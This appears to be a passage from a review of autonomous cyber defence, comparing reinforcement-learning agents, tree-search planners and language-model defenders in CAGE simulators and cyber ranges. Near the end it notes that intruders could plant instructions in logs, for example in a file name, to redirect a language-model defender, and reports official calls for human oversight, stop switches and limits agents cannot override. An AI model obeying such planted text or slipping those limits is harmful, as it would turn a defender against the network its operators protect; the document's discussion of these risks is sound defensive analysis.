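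Suppose 100 simulations have reached the same decision point. Of these, 60 tried restoring a server, with an average return of −12, and 10 tried a decoy, with an average of −12.5. With $c = 2$, restoring scores −12 + 0.55 = −11.45 and the decoy scores −12.5 + 1.36 = −11.14. The next simulation therefore tries the decoy, whose average is worse but less certain because it comes from only ten trials. The decoy's bonus shrinks as it is tried more often, so if it keeps doing badly, the search returns to restoring the server.

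The belief in the first step comes from a particle filter. Suppose it tracks 1,000 possible states, and the attacker holds the server in 100 of them. The defender then receives an alert that has a 60 per cent chance of occurring if the attacker holds the server and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. The filter gives the two groups total weights of 100 × 0.6 = 60 and 900 × 0.1 = 90, then draws 1,000 new states in those proportions. The attacker holds the server in about 400 of the new states, so the defender's estimate of the probability that the server is compromised rises from 10 to 40 per cent.

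Each sampled state also records which script the attacker follows, so the filter's estimate of whether the attacker is B-line or Meander becomes more certain as evidence arrives. This does not require the separate controller that hierarchical DRL agents used. But the filter can only distinguish between attackers included in the model, and Hammar and colleagues did not test an attacker that was missing from it.

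### Causal tree search in CAGE 2

Only one entry in the original CAGE 2 competition used no deep neural network. According to Kiely and colleagues, this entry, a Monte Carlo tree search, scored lowest and was so slow that the organisers could run only two episodes for each combination of attacker and episode length. The competition therefore compared DRL with only one alternative.

Hammar and colleagues made the search faster by removing pointless actions from the tree. They used a diagram of which variables affect which others to work out that a defender gains nothing from starting a decoy that is already running or from cleaning a machine it believes to be clean. Analysing a machine or adding a decoy to it is also pointless if the defender already believes the attacker holds it. Removing these actions made the tree about 90 to 95 per cent smaller.

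Hammar and colleagues compared the causal search with Cardiff University's winning PPO agent. Over 100 steps, with 15 seconds of search per decision, the causal search scored −12.98 against B-line and −15.87 against Meander, while the Cardiff agent scored −13.69 and −17.16. These gaps are small and come from only three random seeds, and Hammar and colleagues note that not all their results are statistically significant, so the two methods are best regarded as equally good on the standard network. Without the causal exclusions, the same search scored much worse, at −29.51 and −44.27, even with 30 seconds per decision.

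Hammar and colleagues describe their method as provably optimal, but the proof holds only in the limit of unlimited search time and sampled states, and only if the exclusions are exact. The practical version approximates the exclusions, and the proof gives no guarantee for a 15-second search.

Some of the benefit may come from tracking the belief state rather than searching. Le and Stadler report that their defender, which combines PPO with a particle filter, also outperforms the Cardiff agent. Comparing it with the causal search in the same tests would help show what the search adds.

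#### A changed network

In another test, Hammar and colleagues randomly rearranged the machines within the user and enterprise subnets for each episode. Against B-line, the Cardiff agent's score fell to −429, while the reported score for the causal search was −13.32. But the causal search has exactly the same score and standard deviation on the standard network. Repeated runs of a randomised search would almost never match so exactly, so the researchers probably reused the earlier result, reasoning that the method doesn't depend on the layout.

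The argument is sound if the planner has a correct model of the new layout. The comparison is less fair to DRL, because the Cardiff agent has a fixed list of hosts and received no retraining. Shuffling the hosts hardly affected KEEP's order-independent graph agents. Planning therefore has a large advantage over an MLP here, but perhaps none over a good graph-based policy. Larger changes, such as a new type of server, might show a clearer difference, because a planner could account for the new server as soon as someone described it in the model.

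#### The cost of a decision

Hammar and colleagues say their causal search uses about a hundredth of the computing time of the Cardiff agent, which trained for 2,000 minutes. The search needs no training, but it has to run at every step. At 15 seconds per decision, it reaches 2,000 minutes after 8,000 decisions, or 80 episodes of 100 steps. After that, the trained agent uses less computing time overall, unless it needs retraining.

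The official CAGE 2 evaluation has nine combinations of attacker and episode length, with 540,000 steps in total. At 15 seconds per step, the causal search would take about 94 days to complete it on one machine. On a real network, a 15-second wait for each decision may be acceptable for an intrusion that spreads over minutes, but not for malware that spreads in seconds.

#### Where the model comes from

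A planner needs a simulator whenever it makes a decision, whereas most DRL defenders need one only for training. Each change to the defended network makes the simulator a little less accurate until someone updates it.

Hammar and colleagues prove that a defender can't work out the effects of its actions in CAGE 2 just by observing the network. For example, logs may show that attacks stopped after a Restore, but not whether they would have stopped anyway. The defender also needs to know how the network works or to run controlled experiments on it.

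In CAGE 2, the researchers could build their model from the simulator's source code. They included a dependency between machines that they call unintuitive, because it is in the code. Emerson and colleagues found bugs in the simulator. It treats one type of decoy as another, applies the penalty reliably for only some exploits, and sometimes doesn't show the defender that an exploit has occurred. A planner whose model matches the code can account for these quirks, and a DRL agent can learn them by trial and error. Neither ability would help on a real network, because there is no source code to copy.

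### Search during training

*ACDZero* (January 2026) combines tree search with DRL in CAGE 4. A graph neural network turns each defender's observations into a vector, and another network learns to predict the next vector and the reward after each action. The search can therefore imagine future steps without running the simulator. It selects the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_1 P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

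where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's average return so far, $N(s,a)$ the number of times the search has tried it, and $P(s,a)$ the probability that the learned policy gives it. This probability matters because the search runs only 16 simulations per decision. A zone with 16 hosts offers 64 combinations of host and action before counting traffic controls, so the search can't try them all even once.

Training then pushes the policy towards the search's choices. If eight of the 16 simulations begin by restoring a particular server, the target probability for that action is 50 per cent. The finished agent uses the policy without search, so it is as fast as an ordinary DRL agent but can't plan afresh when the network changes.

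*ACDZero* reports an average score of −150.03 over 100 episodes, compared with its baseline, KEEP's leaderboard score of −193.68. The gap of 43.65 points is 22.5 per cent of KEEP's loss. The paper gives a figure of 29.2 per cent, which is close to the gap divided by ACDZero's own loss.

The gap is too large to be ordinary evaluation noise, so ACDZero probably does score better than the public version of KEEP. But the gap doesn't show that search is the reason, because the two agents came from different training programs and KEEP's retraining runs differed by even more without any search.

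The right test would be to train ACDZero several times with search and several times without it. The paper lists a version without search, but its score (−193.68) and standard deviation (21.07) are identical to the baseline's. A separately trained agent would be very unlikely to match a leaderboard score to two decimal places, so the row appears to repeat the baseline rather than report a new experiment.

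Other versions give some indirect evidence. Without the step that trains the policy to copy the search, the score was −175.23, and without the random noise that makes the search explore, it was −162.45. Differences of 12 to 25 points are well within the variation between KEEP's training runs, and the paper doesn't say how many training runs each version had.

The paper also reports that ACDZero learns faster, levelling off after about 30,000 episodes compared with 40,000 for the baseline. But each training step takes 2.5 times as much computation. By those figures, ACDZero needs nearly twice as much computation in total, although the paper describes the total time as comparable.

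Even if search explains the whole gap, ACDZero does not outperform the best alternatives. The better of PUNCH Cyber's two rule-based agents scored −142.72, and H-MARL Expert scored −129.53.

### Whether long horizons favour DRL

Hammar and colleagues ran each method in CAGE 2 for 30, 50 and 100 steps, which allows a limited test of the claim that DRL is better over long horizons. These are the scores against B-line.

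| Defender | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff's PPO agent | −3.57 | −6.44 | −13.69 |
| Causal search, 15 seconds per decision | −3.37 | −6.57 | −12.98 |
| Causal search, 0.05 seconds per decision | −4.64 | −9.20 | −25.05 |
| Search without causal exclusions, 30 seconds per decision | −4.50 | −9.88 | −29.51 |

With 15 seconds per decision, the causal search matched DRL at every episode length. With only 0.05 seconds, it lost 30 per cent more points than DRL over 30 steps and 83 per cent more over 100. The search without causal exclusions fell behind in the same way. Longer episodes therefore favour DRL over a search that has too little time or is too unfocused, but not over one with enough time and a good model. DRL's advantage over the weaker searches probably grows because each poor decision gives the attacker more time to do damage in a longer episode.

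This test has one defender, 13 hosts and at most 100 steps, so it is weak evidence about planning in CAGE 4. If each of the five CAGE 4 defenders had 50 possible actions, a planner choosing for all five together would have more than 300 million combinations to consider at every step. It would need to plan for each defender separately or use a learned policy to narrow the choice, as *ACDZero* does in training.

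The 500-step challenges don't support the claim either. Hand-written agents beat PPO by a wide margin in the drone challenge, and the four entries ahead of KEEP in CAGE 4 all relied partly on hand-written rules. These challenges also have more defenders than CAGE 2, so episode length may not explain DRL's weaker results. But they show that a defender can do well over hundreds of steps without learning to look ahead, if its designers already know which early responses prevent later damage.

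Planning also adapts more easily than DRL when priorities change. If a hospital decides that restarting a particular server has become much more disruptive, its staff can raise the penalty for doing so in the planner's model, and the planner's next decision will reflect the change. A DRL policy would normally need retraining, because it was trained with the old penalty.

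## Language-model agents and hybrids

An operator can change the priorities of a defender built on a language model by adding a sentence to its instructions, which is as easy as changing a planner's priorities. A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). That text includes security manuals and incident reports, so the model contains some information about attacks before anyone connects it to a network. *COHORT* (2026) presents this information as a remedy for the difficulty of moving a trained reinforcement-learning agent to a new environment.

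### From alerts to actions

Castro and colleagues built a defender of this kind for CAGE 4 in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*. It handles each step as follows:

1. A wrapper turns the simulator's data into text, which lists the mission phase, the defender's last action and its result, messages from other defenders and any suspicious activity.
2. The program adds fixed instructions that explain the task, the possible actions and the format of the answer.
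3. The model writes an answer one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it.
4. The program reads the action from the answer, which also gives a reason, and passes it to the simulator. If it can't interpret the answer, the defender sleeps for that step.

The model's weights stay the same from step to step, so earlier events can influence a decision only if the program includes them in the prompt. To save tokens, Castro and colleagues sent only the instructions and the current observation, so the prompt included the model's last action but none before it.

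Language-model agents could have a much longer memory. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) compared frontier models that could read between 128,000 and a million tokens at once. If each step took 200 tokens, a 500-step episode would need only 100,000. But a defender that reread the growing record at every step would process about 25 million tokens per episode, unless the program stored and reused earlier computations.

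| | Language-model agent | Trained DRL policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at the start | General security knowledge from text | Only what its designers build in |
| After a change to the network or priorities | Needs a new description | Needs retraining, unless its design allows for the change |
| Main cost | Each decision | Training |
| Usual input | Text of any kind, including past events | The current observation, in a fixed format |
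| Sources of inconsistency | Random choice of tokens, wording of the prompt | Random choice of actions, differences between training runs |

Language-model defenders are much slower than DRL defenders. Castro and colleagues' experiments took an average of 45 seconds with five DRL defenders and 4,705 seconds with five defenders using the fastest language model they tried. If those times cover both 500-step episodes in each experiment, the language model took about one second per decision. That is much faster than the 15 seconds the causal tree search needed in CAGE 2.

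### An early test in CAGE 4

Castro and colleagues tested small OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o3-mini) and DeepSeek-V3, all now superseded. They prompted the models to act as a cybersecurity expert. They left out the reward and did not mention that the network was simulated, because they wanted to see how the models would respond to a realistic incident.

Neither prompt scored higher with both models. With GPT-4o-mini as one of the five defenders, plain instructions scored −2,888 and the expert role scored −3,810. With o1-mini, plain instructions scored −3,891 and the expert role scored −3,022. Each experiment had only two episodes, so some of these differences may be noise.

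The defenders also exchanged CAGE 4's eight-bit messages. Five bits marked the areas from which the sender had seen malicious activity, two gave the level of compromise in its own area, and one showed whether the sender was busy. For comparison, the researchers retrained KEEP with the same messages.

Across several types of attacker, the KEEP team averaged −493 and the GPT-4o-mini team −2,547. A gap this large is unlikely to be noise, even with so few episodes. Against an attacker focused on disrupting services, the GPT-4o-mini team scored worse than no defence.

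The researchers chose GPT-4o-mini for the full team because it was fast, so this was not a test of the best available language model. They also tried mixed teams, in which one language model guarded the headquarters and KEEP agents guarded the other four areas. o3-mini scored best in the mixed teams, but the researchers did not report results for an all-o3-mini team.

Besides omitting Sleep, the prompt included a warning that Restore disrupts users, which may be why the models avoided Restore. In the recorded episode, 93 of o3-mini's decisions concerned its own failed decoys or analyses, and another 101 concerned its unfinished actions. Together, these made up nearly 40 per cent of its decisions. The model also sometimes attributed messages to the wrong defender.

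These written reasons make a language-model agent easier to inspect than a DRL policy. But the reasons are also generated text, and may not describe what determined the agent's choice.

### One model on networks of three sizes

*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, October 2026) reports a much more favourable result on Cyberwheel networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts. Every five steps, a planner chooses a subnet to defend. At each step, an executor can place a decoy in that subnet, isolate a host there or do nothing.

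The researchers trained a separate DRL planner and executor for each of three networks. They then replaced either the planner alone or both parts with a language model that had not been trained for the task and used the same weights on every network. Each combination ran for 20 episodes of 100 steps against one scripted attacker. The table shows how many times per episode the attacker moved to another host, followed by how many times it disrupted its target.

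| Planner and executor | 15 hosts | 100 hosts | 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRL for both, retrained for each network | 5.3 / 1.2 | 14.9 / 5.1 | 18.0 / 15.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B as planner, DRL as executor | 7.2 / 16.5 | 12.0 / 3.2 | 11.8 / 9.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B for both | 1.2 / 0.1 | 1.4 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B for both | 2.1 / 0.6 | 2.3 / 0.3 | 1.2 / 0.1 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B for both | 6.4 / 0.2 | 10.2 / 3.2 | 1.9 / 0.9 |
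| Trendyol-70B for both | 1.3 / 0.1 | 8.7 / 2.8 | 14.5 / 11.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B for both | 10.6 / 4.5 | 17.9 / 5.8 | 17.0 / 14.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters, was almost equally effective on all three network sizes. Trendyol-70B, a security model with the same number of parameters, did well on the smallest network and badly on the largest. Specialised security training therefore does not guarantee that a model can handle a larger network.

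The researchers conclude that a language model helps much more when it chooses individual actions as well as planning. But the results for language models used only as planners are hard to interpret. On the largest network, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B produced identical figures on every measure when paired with the DRL executor. Either all three chose equivalent subnets, or the executor behaved the same way whichever subnet they chose. Testing a DRL planner with a language-model executor, which the researchers propose as future work, would help separate the effects of the two roles.

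A more serious problem with the measures is that the published results include neither the total reward nor the number of healthy hosts isolated, even though the reward deducts 10 points for isolating one. A defender that cut off much of the network could therefore do very well on the published figures. The DRL agents were trained to avoid that penalty, so they may have allowed more intrusions in order to cause fewer interruptions.

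Doppalapudi and colleagues also say they did not try to match the two approaches in training data or computing time. The DRL baseline may have needed more training on the larger networks, and a graph-based policy might have needed no retraining. The study did not compare either approach with a simple rule, and all its results come from one random seed. It is good evidence that one language model can work on networks of very different sizes, but weaker evidence that it defends them better than DRL could.

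### Defenders on cyber ranges

Stronger models have defended cyber ranges that run real software. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) used language models as both attackers and defenders. Its ranges included eight scenarios of 2 to 30 hosts and two military networks of about 15 and 20 hosts. The attackers succeeded in 41 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the range, when there was no defender, and in 0 to 55 per cent when language models defended.

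Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was by far the best attacker. In defence, alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own machines, matched the frontier model on the eight scenarios and the military scenario. On an enterprise network, it detected the attacker about ten times faster, in roughly 20 minutes.

The results depended heavily on monitoring, because every successful move between machines used valid credentials. A login with a stolen password can look like ordinary work, and even a better model can't respond to activity the sensors don't record. These tests show that language-model defenders can obstruct capable attackers on real software, but not how a DRL policy would do on the same ranges.

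METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found rapid progress on other long tasks. It measures task length by how long a skilled person takes, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time. This horizon has been doubling every several months. The tasks mostly involve software and have checkable answers. They don't test network defence, where an opponent reacts and a wrong action can interrupt other people's work. Still, the trend suggests that results from 2025 models are a poor guide to how current models perform.

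### Language models that help to train DRL agents

A hybrid can use the language model only during training, which avoids its cost and delay when the network is under attack. *Ask the Expert* does this by changing the reward. Its training program collects situations in which the attacker has just spread to another host. After the first 20 rounds, it sends up to 20 of these situations to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite every ten rounds and asks which action suits each host. In CAGE 2, the model can recommend Analyse, Remove or Restore.

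If the DRL agent's own choice on a newly compromised host matches the advice, the program increases the recorded reward:

$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + \beta \cdot w(a_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, $\beta$ is 0.01, and $w(a_t)$ is the weight of the chosen action. The recommended action has a weight of 1, and related actions have weights from 0.15 to 0.5. If the agent chooses an action with no weight, the reward stays the same. PPO then trains on the new rewards, and the finished policy runs without the language model.

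The table gives average scores over 100-step episodes after about 300,000 training steps. The last column shows the best of three versions of a standard method that rewards the agent for reducing the visible threat.

| Competition and attacker | *Ask the Expert* | Ordinary PPO | Standard reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −22.3 | −25.9 | −34.4 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −9.7 | −27.7 | −18.0 |
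| CAGE 2, B-line | −17.9 | −21.5 | −24.7 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −28.6 | −30.4 | −34.2 |

In CAGE 2, the new method's advantage over PPO was larger early in training. After 100,000 steps, the new method scored −61.3 against B-line and PPO scored −89.7. By the end of training, the gap had narrowed to 3.6 points against B-line and 1.8 against Meander. The method therefore mainly speeds up learning in CAGE 2. Its final scores are still worse than those of Cardiff's winning agent, which scored −13.7 against B-line and −17.2 against Meander.

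It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the language model. With 2,048 steps per round, the program would query the model only about 13 times in 300,000 steps. When the latest advice omits a newly compromised host, the program gives Restore the full bonus on that host. A fixed rule that always rewarded Restore in these situations might therefore help almost as much, but the study did not test one. Unlike the standard shaping method, the program also uses a breakdown of the reward to identify compromised hosts.

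Language models can also write the whole reward. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a description of Cyberwheel and a reward table written by experts, and asked it to make the defender more proactive. The experts' table deducted 20 points for placing a decoy, while one of the model's tables added 20 points, plus 2 recurring points, and deducted points for doing nothing.

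They trained PPO defenders on a 15-host network with these rewards and concluded that the approach can produce effective defences. But a reward for each decoy gives the agent points even when there is no attacker, and three decoys would add more than the 50 points at stake when an attacker disrupts its target. Total rewards from different reward tables are also not comparable, so a fair test needs a separate measure, such as how often the attacker reaches its goal. Language models can save experts time in writing rewards, but someone still has to decide what the organisation wants to protect.

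### Copying a language model into a small policy

In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to copy a language model's choices, without using a reward. The language model was a security model with 8 billion parameters, and the small network has 64,910. They used a modified version of CAGE 2 in which scores can be positive.

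The researchers first improved the prompt through repeated trials, which raised the language model's average score by about 35 per cent to roughly 70. For 240 episodes, the small network then had to take the action that the language model recommended. Training reduced the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(a_t^{\text{teacher}} \mid s_t)$$

where $a_t^{\text{teacher}}$ is the recommended action. If the small network gives that action a probability of 10 per cent, the loss is 2.3. At 90 per cent, it is only 0.1.

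The copy kept the language model's performance and beat ordinary PPO. Over 50,000 episodes, some PPO runs overtook it, but the PPO average never stayed above it. The researchers repeated the process on nine networks of 4 to 12 hosts, with the same language model and prompt structure but a new copy for each network. PPO caught up within about 1,250 episodes on four of these networks and overtook the copy on the seven-host one. On those five networks, the language model mostly helped early in training.

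When the researchers let the copy continue learning from the reward, its score fell to PPO's level. None of the seven remedies they tried raised it consistently above the language model's. Tholl and colleagues suggest that the reward favours a different policy from the language model's. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the language model scored higher on the same reward. PPO may have failed to find or keep the better policy, perhaps because its critic misjudged the copied actions or because it discounts later rewards.

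### Planning the response to an incident

The simulators discussed so far limit agents to a short list of actions. Hammar and colleagues (2025) instead let a language model propose any response in words, such as copying an infected server's disk before wiping it. Their system advises human operators, so it is not autonomous in the sense used here, but an autonomous agent could also use the same planning method.

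One system uses a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, further trained on 68,000 examples of incidents paired with suitable responses. When an incident occurs, the system looks up the vulnerabilities and addresses named in the logs and adds current information about them to the prompt. This lets the model recommend a specific remedy for a vulnerability discovered after its training.

The system summarises progress in six yes-or-no entries. They record whether responders have contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system and restored services. At each step, the model suggests three actions and simulates what would follow each one. For action $a$ in state $s$, the estimated number of actions until recovery is

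$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = 1 + \sum_{s'} p_\theta(s' \mid s, a, I)\,\tilde{J}(s')$$

Here $I$ is the description of the incident, $p_\theta$ is the model's prediction of the next state, and $\tilde{J}(s')$ is the predicted number of further actions from there. The system picks the action with the lowest total. A useless action leaves the situation unchanged and adds a step, so the system should reject it if the model predicts its effects correctly.

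Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it brings recovery no closer. They prove that the system will avoid such actions, given enough simulations and at least one useful suggestion, if

$$\delta > 2\eta\,\|J\|_\infty\,(\|\tilde{J}\|_\infty + 1)$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest improvement from a useful action, $\eta$ limits the total error in the model's predicted probabilities, and the other two terms are the longest actual and predicted recovery times. This is a very strict condition. If both recovery times are six actions and each useful action saves one, $\eta$ must be below 1/84, or about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 2. Few real incidents are likely to be that predictable.

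The system can also fail if all three suggestions are useless. They come from the same model and logs, so a misleading log could make all three useless. This could therefore happen more often than the 0.8 per cent of the time expected if each suggestion had an independent 20 per cent chance of being useless.

The practical evidence comes from 25 recorded incidents and five false alarms. The system's recovery times were up to 22 per cent shorter than those of the full DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. It performed about as well as PPO, which needed separate training for each incident. Recovery times count actions, not minutes, so unplugging a server counts as much as rebuilding it. Because the attacks were recorded, no attacker could react to the response.

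### Better generalisation or more knowledge

A language model that defends an unfamiliar network well may be working out a response to a new situation, or it may be relying on what it learned in training about similar networks. The difference may not matter much to an organisation with an ordinary office network, since either ability would help. It matters when the network has unusual equipment or the attacker uses a new technique, because the model's existing knowledge may then be missing or wrong. In Castro and colleagues' tests, for example, a model treated the Remove action as disconnecting a host until the researchers defined it as removing malicious processes.

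The current evidence doesn't settle the question. Doppalapudi and colleagues changed the size of the network but kept the same attacker and actions, and they left new topologies and attackers to future work. The networks, attacker and actions they used are also familiar from published security material. The CAGE simulators' code has been public for years, so a recent model's training data may even include descriptions of B-line and Meander.

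A good test of a language-model agent would use networks and attackers created after the model was trained, and would vary how useful the model's prior knowledge is. In one version, hosts and services would have their usual names and behave as expected. In another, they would have invented names, and some would follow unusual rules explained in the prompt. The underlying decision problem would be the same in both, so any drop in the model's score would show how much it had relied on prior knowledge. The change of names would not affect a DRL policy that takes only numerical input.

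The test should also include a graph-based DRL policy with no retraining, a DRL specialist trained on each new network, a simple rule-based defender, and a defender that does nothing. All should receive the same alerts. The specialist's results would show how much better a defender could do, and the rule-based defender's would show whether the task needs much reasoning. Measuring how long the specialist must train to match the language model would show how much training the language model saves.

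### Official positions in late 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises caution. In its *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI the same way attackers do, because an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit worked, while a defender often has no clear sign of success. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon also argues that defenders act on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent.

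Chismon says that organisations can't yet rely on AI agents to choose and carry out defensive actions. He considers making such actions safe enough an unsolved problem, and recommends starting with low-risk work, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. Under the NCSC's framework, the risk of automating an action depends on its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those criteria, placing a decoy on an office network is a much better first candidate for automation than reinstalling a hospital's main server.

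The NCSC's other guidance is similar. A blog post reprinted by New Business summarises advice from the NCSC and its international partners to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks. DIGIT reports that the NCSC also warns against relying on prompts alone to control an agent. For riskier uses, it recommends human oversight together with technical limits that the agent can't override.

The NCSC nevertheless plans to build such agents. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a national system that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the system would use red and blue agents and require AI reliable and explainable enough for production use.

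The US Army is moving faster towards deployment. In August 2026, it asked companies for agents that can read its network sensors and carry out defensive actions, in a pilot called Project Griffin. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, said the agents would respond together with a human operator, or perhaps autonomously in future. Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, lists the main requirements:

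- a complete record of every action
- confidence thresholds that administrators can adjust
- a switch that stops pending autonomous actions within seconds
- a way to undo the agents' commands

SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) lists changing firewalls and patching vulnerabilities among the agents' functions. An undo command can reverse a firewall change that blocks users, but they will still have lost the hours they were blocked.

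Army officials also worry about the price of tokens and about attacks on the agents themselves. A language-model defender reads logs, and an intruder may be able to insert instructions into them, for example in a file name. Tholl and colleagues list this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, among the risks they did not test.

The Army received more than 100 submissions. In October 2026, it chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026).

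Army Cyber Command already uses AI agents on the Army's part of the US military network. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that the agents first practise in an isolated environment, and that people check their work and retrain them before the next task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that none had strayed from its limits so far and that his staff loosen those limits gradually. The Army's use of these agents shows that it trusts them with some supervised work, but it has not published success rates or the number of harmful mistakes, so we cannot tell how well they defend a network.

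## From simulators to working networks

Almost every DRL score so far comes from a simulator. A few research teams have run learned defenders against attacks on real software, where alerts are unreliable and commands sometimes fail.

### Two kinds of error

Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between simulated hosts, users and attackers and real ones. The modelling gap comes from turning a defence problem into the observations, actions, time steps and rewards that reinforcement learning needs. Training on a live network with real users and attackers would close the virtualisation gap but not the modelling gap, because someone would still have to decide what the agent observes and what counts as success.

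*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, a Swedish study from 2026, has examples of every kind, partly because the researchers published a list of what went wrong.

| Source of error | Example from the Swedish study |
|---|---|
| Hosts | The attacker usually took over a machine's root account, and deleting that account broke the machine |
| Users | Simulated employees switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down |
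| Attackers | The simulator let a defender block the attacker completely, but on the range the attacker always kept one machine |
| Observations | A fault meant that attempts to reach other subnets never appeared in the agents' input |
| Actions | Some commands failed because a queue was full, while the software assumed that they had worked |
| Time steps | The simulator moved in tidy turns, but on the range some alerts arrived after the defender had disabled the machine they concerned |
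| Rewards | The attack tool did not steal data, so the score counted a machine's data as read and altered once the attacker had full control |

One error can also cause another. The first version of the command to isolate a machine stopped it from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer monitor the machines of greatest concern. The researchers corrected this, removed the option to delete accounts and stopped the simulated employees from switching machines on. The missing alerts and the attacker's permanent foothold went unnoticed until the experiments were over.

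### The Swedish experiment

Earlier tests of learned defenders on emulated networks used fewer than ten hosts, and the agents were tied to one network layout. The Swedish network ran on a cyber range owned by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. It had 37 Windows or Linux virtual machines in four subnets and supported maintenance, purchasing and payroll.

An automated tool, Lore, attacked the network for two hours at a time, about as long as it needs to reach its goals when unopposed. In its guided setting, Lore skips machines that are off the fastest route to the payroll server. In its exploratory setting, it chooses targets more randomly and can use more techniques. In some episodes, simulated employees also exchanged emails, opened files and used remote desktops.

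Every 30 seconds, the defender could shut down a machine, isolate it by blocking its traffic to and from other subnets, or wait. It could not reverse a shutdown or an isolation. At each step, it lost points for every machine that the attacker had taken or that it had disabled itself. For an office computer, the penalty per step was seven points if the attacker had taken it, five if the defender had shut it down and 2.5 if the defender had isolated it.

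The researchers trained two graph-based agents entirely in simulation, for two million steps. At 30 seconds per step, the same training on the range would have taken nearly two years. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) describe the training environment. They created 30 versions of the network by leaving out machines at random, and varied the attacker and its starting point. The agents then defended the range without retraining.

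The researchers trained one agent with perfect alerts and another with noisy ones, where each possible attack step had a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alert if it had not happened and a 1 per cent chance of going unreported if it had. They compared both agents with a heuristic that disables any machine with an alert, and with a defender that does nothing. Five people with experience of analysing logs did the same job, always with simulated employees present.

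The 134 episodes produced these average scores:

| Defender | Exploratory attacker, no users | Exploratory attacker, users | Guided attacker, no users | Guided attacker, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −11,020 | −10,875 | −2,904 | −2,883 |
| Heuristic | −11,586 | −12,157 | −4,721 | −9,525 |
| DRL trained without noise | −12,422 | −14,270 | −6,307 | −13,205 |
| DRL trained with noise | −7,779 | −8,597 | −3,214 | −5,812 |
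| Human operators | – | −2,875 | – | −2,956 |

The noise-trained agent was the best automated defender against the exploratory attacker. Against the guided attacker, doing nothing beat every automated agent, with or without users. Of the two DRL agents, only the noise-trained one was more efficient overall than the heuristic, although the study's abstract makes this claim for both. The other scored worse than the heuristic in all four conditions.

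Against the exploratory attacker, the noise-trained agent's lead over doing nothing is uncertain. Each automated defender had about 30 episodes, or seven or eight per condition if they were evenly spread. The agent's scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4,745 points when users were present, because it sometimes let the attacker reach the office computers. Assuming an even spread, its lead of 2,278 points with users is only about 1.3 times the standard error. The agent also led without users, and the two leads combined are about twice their standard error, which is borderline. Scores against the guided attacker varied much less, so the automated agents' failure there is well established.

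### Why doing nothing scored so well

Each score combines the points lost to the attacker with the points lost through the defender's actions. Separating these for the episodes with users shows where the active defenders lost points.

| Defender | Exploratory: lost to the attacker | Exploratory: cost of defence | Guided: lost to the attacker | Guided: cost of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 |
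| Heuristic | 2,050 | 10,107 | 1,479 | 8,046 |
| DRL trained without noise | 1,815 | 12,456 | 1,435 | 11,770 |
| DRL trained with noise | 3,032 | 5,565 | 1,655 | 4,157 |
| Human operators | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,141 | 815 |

All the active defenders obstructed the attacker. The agent trained without noise prevented 83 per cent of the losses to the exploratory attacker, more than any other automated defender. But its own actions lost as many points as keeping about ten office computers switched off for the whole two hours. The guided attacker took so few valuable machines that even a few mistakes by a defender lost more points than the attack. Shutting down three office computers at the start would have lost 3,600 points, compared with 2,883 for letting the attacker carry on.

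Most of the mistakes came from false alerts, which the researchers measured by running the network without an attacker. In each 30-second interval, the average probability of a false alert for a given attack step was 1.7 per cent without users and 3.3 per cent with them. At the higher rate, a defender would receive about eight false alerts for each attack step over two hours. A rule that disables a machine after its first alert would soon disable much of the network, even without an attack.

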